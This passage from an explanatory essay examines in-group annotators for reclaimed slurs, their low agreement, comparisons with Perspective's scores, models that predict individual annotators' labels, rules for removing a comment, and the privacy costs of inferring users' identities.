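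The annotators answered seven questions about each post, including whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and whether it was reclaimed for pride or among insiders (Jeshion's distinction). They also judged whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, once assuming the author was in-group and once assuming the author was not. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for five of the questions.

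| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What kind of reclamation is it? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the slur derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Who is the target? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

No question reached an alpha above 0.33 for any slur. Treating both kinds of reclamation as one barely helped.

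The author's assumed identity still made a large difference on average. Annotators wanted to report 24% of the n-word posts if the author was Black and 54% if not. The shares were 29% and 56% for the f-word, and 41% and 56% for the b-word.

The alpha of −0.06 may mean that annotators disagreed about the rule more than about individual posts. Suppose three of the six annotators of the n-word posts report every post by an outsider, because they think outsiders should never say the word, and the other three report none. They then split three to three on every such post, which produces a negative alpha. The real annotators were surely less rigid.

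Interviews with seven annotators suggest other reasons for the disagreement. One trans interviewee didn't use the f-word because they thought it was mainly for gay men to reclaim. By that standard, they were an outsider to the word despite belonging to the LGBTQ community. Another interviewee grew up in Nigeria, where people around them used other slurs more than the n-word. Both interviewees who discussed the b-word first knew it as a misogynistic insult and encountered friendly uses later.

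The researchers then compared the annotators with Perspective's score for identity attacks. For each post, they took the share of annotators who wanted to report it and calculated how far Perspective's score was from that share. For example, suppose one of six annotators would report an n-word post by a Black author, four of six would report it from anyone else, and Perspective gives it 0.60. (These numbers are invented.)

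| Assumed author | Share who would report the post | Perspective's score | Distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In-group | 1/6, or 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Out-group | 4/6, or 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

The final measure is the average distance over all 100 posts, where a lower number means closer agreement. For the n-word, the distance was 0.42 for in-group authors and 0.14 for out-group authors. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* concludes that Perspective in effect scores posts as if an outsider wrote them. This doesn't hold for every slur, since the in-group and out-group distances were 0.31 and 0.30 for the f-word and 0.18 and 0.22 for the b-word.

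The 0.14 also doesn't show that Perspective distinguished hateful posts by out-group authors from the rest. It gave no n-word post a score below 0.40, and the annotators wanted to report about half of them. If Perspective gave every post 0.60 and the annotators split evenly on each one, the distance would be only 0.10, even though every post got the same score. One of the largest gaps for out-group authors was on the post "i hate being called a [n-word]", where Perspective's score was 0.50 higher than the share of annotators who would report it, even when they assumed that the author wasn't Black.

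The rule for combining the answers also mattered. On a related measure, the distance for n-word posts by in-group authors was 0.27 if a post counted as hate speech whenever at least one annotator would report it, and 0.74 if most annotators had to agree.

The study has serious limits. The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, so the annotators probably know far more about AI and moderation than most people in their communities. The paper gives six annotators for the f-word and nine for the b-word in one place, but reverses these numbers in another. Its label counts support the first version. The b-word annotators also left about 12% of their answers blank, sometimes because the word referred to a dog.

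The annotators received no training, because the researchers believed that people from these networks already understood the importance of careful annotation. The questions about reporting were descriptive, since each annotator answered according to what they wanted. Detailed prescriptive guidelines greatly raised agreement in another experiment, and might have done so here. No outsiders labelled these posts, so the low alphas don't show that in-group annotators agree less or judge worse than outsiders would.

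### What in-group annotators are good for

These studies support hiring in-group annotators for some kinds of text more than others. People who know a community's language can recognise a coded insult, an affectionate nickname or a phrase in AAE that outsiders misread. If the label measures distress, they are also the right people to ask.

LGBTQ annotators have less of an advantage with quotation. A straight annotator who pays attention can see as well as a gay one that the bus victim is repeating someone else's insult. The comment about the "bigotry" suggests that LGBTQ annotators sometimes pay closer attention when the subject is their own group, but other annotators might do as well if they were asked clearly who is speaking.

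For the Pride greeting, a gay annotator will recognise how gay friends talk, but he still doesn't know who wrote it.

The work is also hard on in-group annotators, who are paid to read abuse about people like themselves. Goyal and colleagues limited this exposure by choosing only 30% of their comments from those that Perspective scored above 0.6, and they offered annotators a chatroom for support. Annotators may also have to reveal their sexuality to qualify, which Fleisig and colleagues point out could be dangerous in a country that persecutes people for it.

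### Keeping every annotator's answer

Davani and colleagues recommend releasing each annotator's labels, rather than only one combined label per text, anonymously and with consent, as Goyal and colleagues did. Anyone who doubts a majority label can then see who dissented, or combine the answers differently. Texts with low agreement can also be useful for training. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that their labels weren't random and still helped systems learn to detect offensive language.

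Davani and colleagues go further and train a model to predict each annotator's labels. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech by 18 annotators, with at least three annotators for most posts. Their best model has a shared part that processes the text, followed by a small separate part for each annotator. During training, each separate part learns only from the posts its annotator labelled, while the shared part learns from all of them. For a new post, the model predicts how all 18 annotators would label it and takes the majority, so the vote happens after training instead of before it.

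This model had an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. Its precision was higher (0.59 against 0.50), but its recall was lower (0.60 against 0.69). On the 1,945 posts where the two models disagreed, the new model made about 890 fewer false positives but missed about 290 more hateful posts. Many of the false positives it avoided contained slurs or the names of social groups, so the method may help avoid flagging harmless uses of such words.

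All these figures use the annotators' majority vote as the correct answer, so they can't show that predicting individual annotators' labels leads to the right label for comments that the majority got wrong.

The method also estimates how much people would disagree about a post. The measure is

disagreement = (number who say hateful × number who say harmless) / (number of annotators)²

If the 18 predicted answers split nine to nine, their variance is 81/324, or 0.25, the highest possible value. If they split 17 to one, it is 17/324, or about 0.05. The variance averaged 0.170 when the model's final answer was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, so a website could send posts with high variance to a human moderator. This would catch many mistakes but would miss a quotation that nearly all the annotators would misread, because the model would predict that they agree.

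Training a model to predict the labels of 18 annotators separately took only about 9% longer than training the ordinary model, but some datasets have thousands of annotators who each label very little. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and predicts each group's answer. It reports better results than majority voting or predicting every individual, with less computation than the latter. The groups needn't correspond to communities, though, and one might consist of everyone who flags all swear words.

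### Predicting the targeted group's opinion

Fleisig and colleagues try to predict how members of the targeted group would rate a comment. One model identifies the group or groups the comment targets. A second model takes the comment and a short description of an annotator, with details such as their age, race, politics and experience of toxic comments, and predicts how offensive that person would rate the comment on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers combine the two models by predicting the ratings of annotators who belong to the targeted group.

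The prediction of the group's average rating was off by 0.59 points on average, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. That is a real improvement, but an error of 0.59 is large on a five-point scale. If a website removed comments that the targeted group would rate 2 or higher, the group's actual rating of a comment predicted at 1.7 could easily be above or below 2.

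The first model also sometimes misidentifies the groups that a comment targets. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly the right ones for 81%. For roughly one comment in five, the predicted opinion would therefore come from groups that the comment didn't target.

A description of an annotator improves predictions of their ratings most when it combines several facts. A model given only annotators' race predicted their individual ratings no better than one given no information about them. Adding the kinds of social media they used and whether they thought toxic comments were a problem cut the average error from 0.88 to 0.79, which matched a model given full demographic information. Projects that only want better predictions might therefore not need to ask annotators about their sexuality, but they would still have to ask to find out which annotators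 a homophobic comment targets.

Removing annotators' names doesn't guarantee their privacy. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, more than 91% of the distinct combinations of survey and demographic answers belonged to only one annotator. Someone who knew a few facts about a colleague might be able to find that person's row and see how they had rated 20 comments.

Fleisig and colleagues warn that their system might treat a group as if it had one opinion, and say the system shouldn't replace recruiting members of that group. They suggest using it to find comments that people from a particular community should read. This is sensible because a wrong prediction would only waste some annotators' time.

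### Keeping or removing one comment

A website that preserves all this disagreement may still have only two options for each comment. Suppose ten annotators read the bus victim's story, three of them gay. One of the three gay annotators and five of the seven straight ones want it removed. (The numbers are invented.)

| Rule: remove the comment if | Votes that count | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Most annotators want it removed | 6 of 10 | Removed |
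| At least 80% of annotators want it removed | 6 of 10 | Kept |
| Most gay annotators want it removed | 1 of 3 | Kept |
| Any gay annotator wants it removed | 1 of 3 | Removed |

All four rules use the same ten answers, and the data doesn't determine which rule is right. The owner has to decide whose answers count and how many of those answers are needed to remove a comment.

The second choice depends on how bad the owner thinks each mistake is. If *p* is the probability that a comment is abusive, removing it does less expected harm than keeping it when

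*p* > harm of a wrong removal / (harm of a wrong removal + harm of leaving abuse up)

If deleting a victim's story is as bad as leaving up an insult, the threshold for removing a post is a 0.5 probability that it is an insult. If deleting the story is twice as bad, the threshold is 2/3. An owner who treated the 6 out of 10 votes as a probability of 0.6 would remove the story in the first case and keep it in the second. But the share of annotators who object is a poor estimate of that probability when they may all have made the same mistake about a quotation.

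Giving the targeted group the final say doesn't resolve every disagreement either. Its members may disagree with each other, as they did over all three slurs, and some comments involve two groups. If a gay man describes homophobic abuse by members of a religious minority, gay readers may see his comment as testimony and religious readers as an attack on their faith. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has difficulty with such comments.

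Some websites let each user choose what to filter instead of making one decision for everyone. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites a user study in which a participant objected to an "n-word" switch because Black users who turned it on to avoid abuse might also lose their friends' posts. Filters also shift moderation work onto users, and the website still has to decide how to handle illegal comments.

### The cost of knowing who the author is

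Knowing whether a commenter belongs to the group a slur targets would settle many disputes over reclaimed slurs, so a website might try to infer this from users' profiles, friends and past posts. Adding author biographies lowered most systems' scores in MultiPRIDE, but a large platform has much more information about its users than a biography provides. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* opposes predicting users' identities, even if it would improve moderation, because such predictions support surveillance.

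To use this information, the website would need a record of who is probably gay, Black or transgender, including people who never told it. Somebody could steal the record, or a government that punishes homosexuality could demand it. Deleting each guess after using it would reduce this risk, but the website could still make the guess again on request.

The guesses would also often be wrong. Suppose 5% of a website's users are gay and its software classifies 90% of gay users and 90% of straight users correctly. Among 1,000 users, it would label 45 of the 50 gay users and 95 of the 950 straight users as gay, so more than two thirds of the people it labels gay would be straight. Those 95 straight users would be allowed to use the slur, while the five gay users it misses might have their friendly posts removed.

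Asking users to state their identity voluntarily is less intrusive, though abusers can lie. A website could also let users explain themselves when they appeal a removal, so that it learns private information only about people who choose to share it. Even then, a gay man who isn't out has to either disclose that he is gay or leave his post down.
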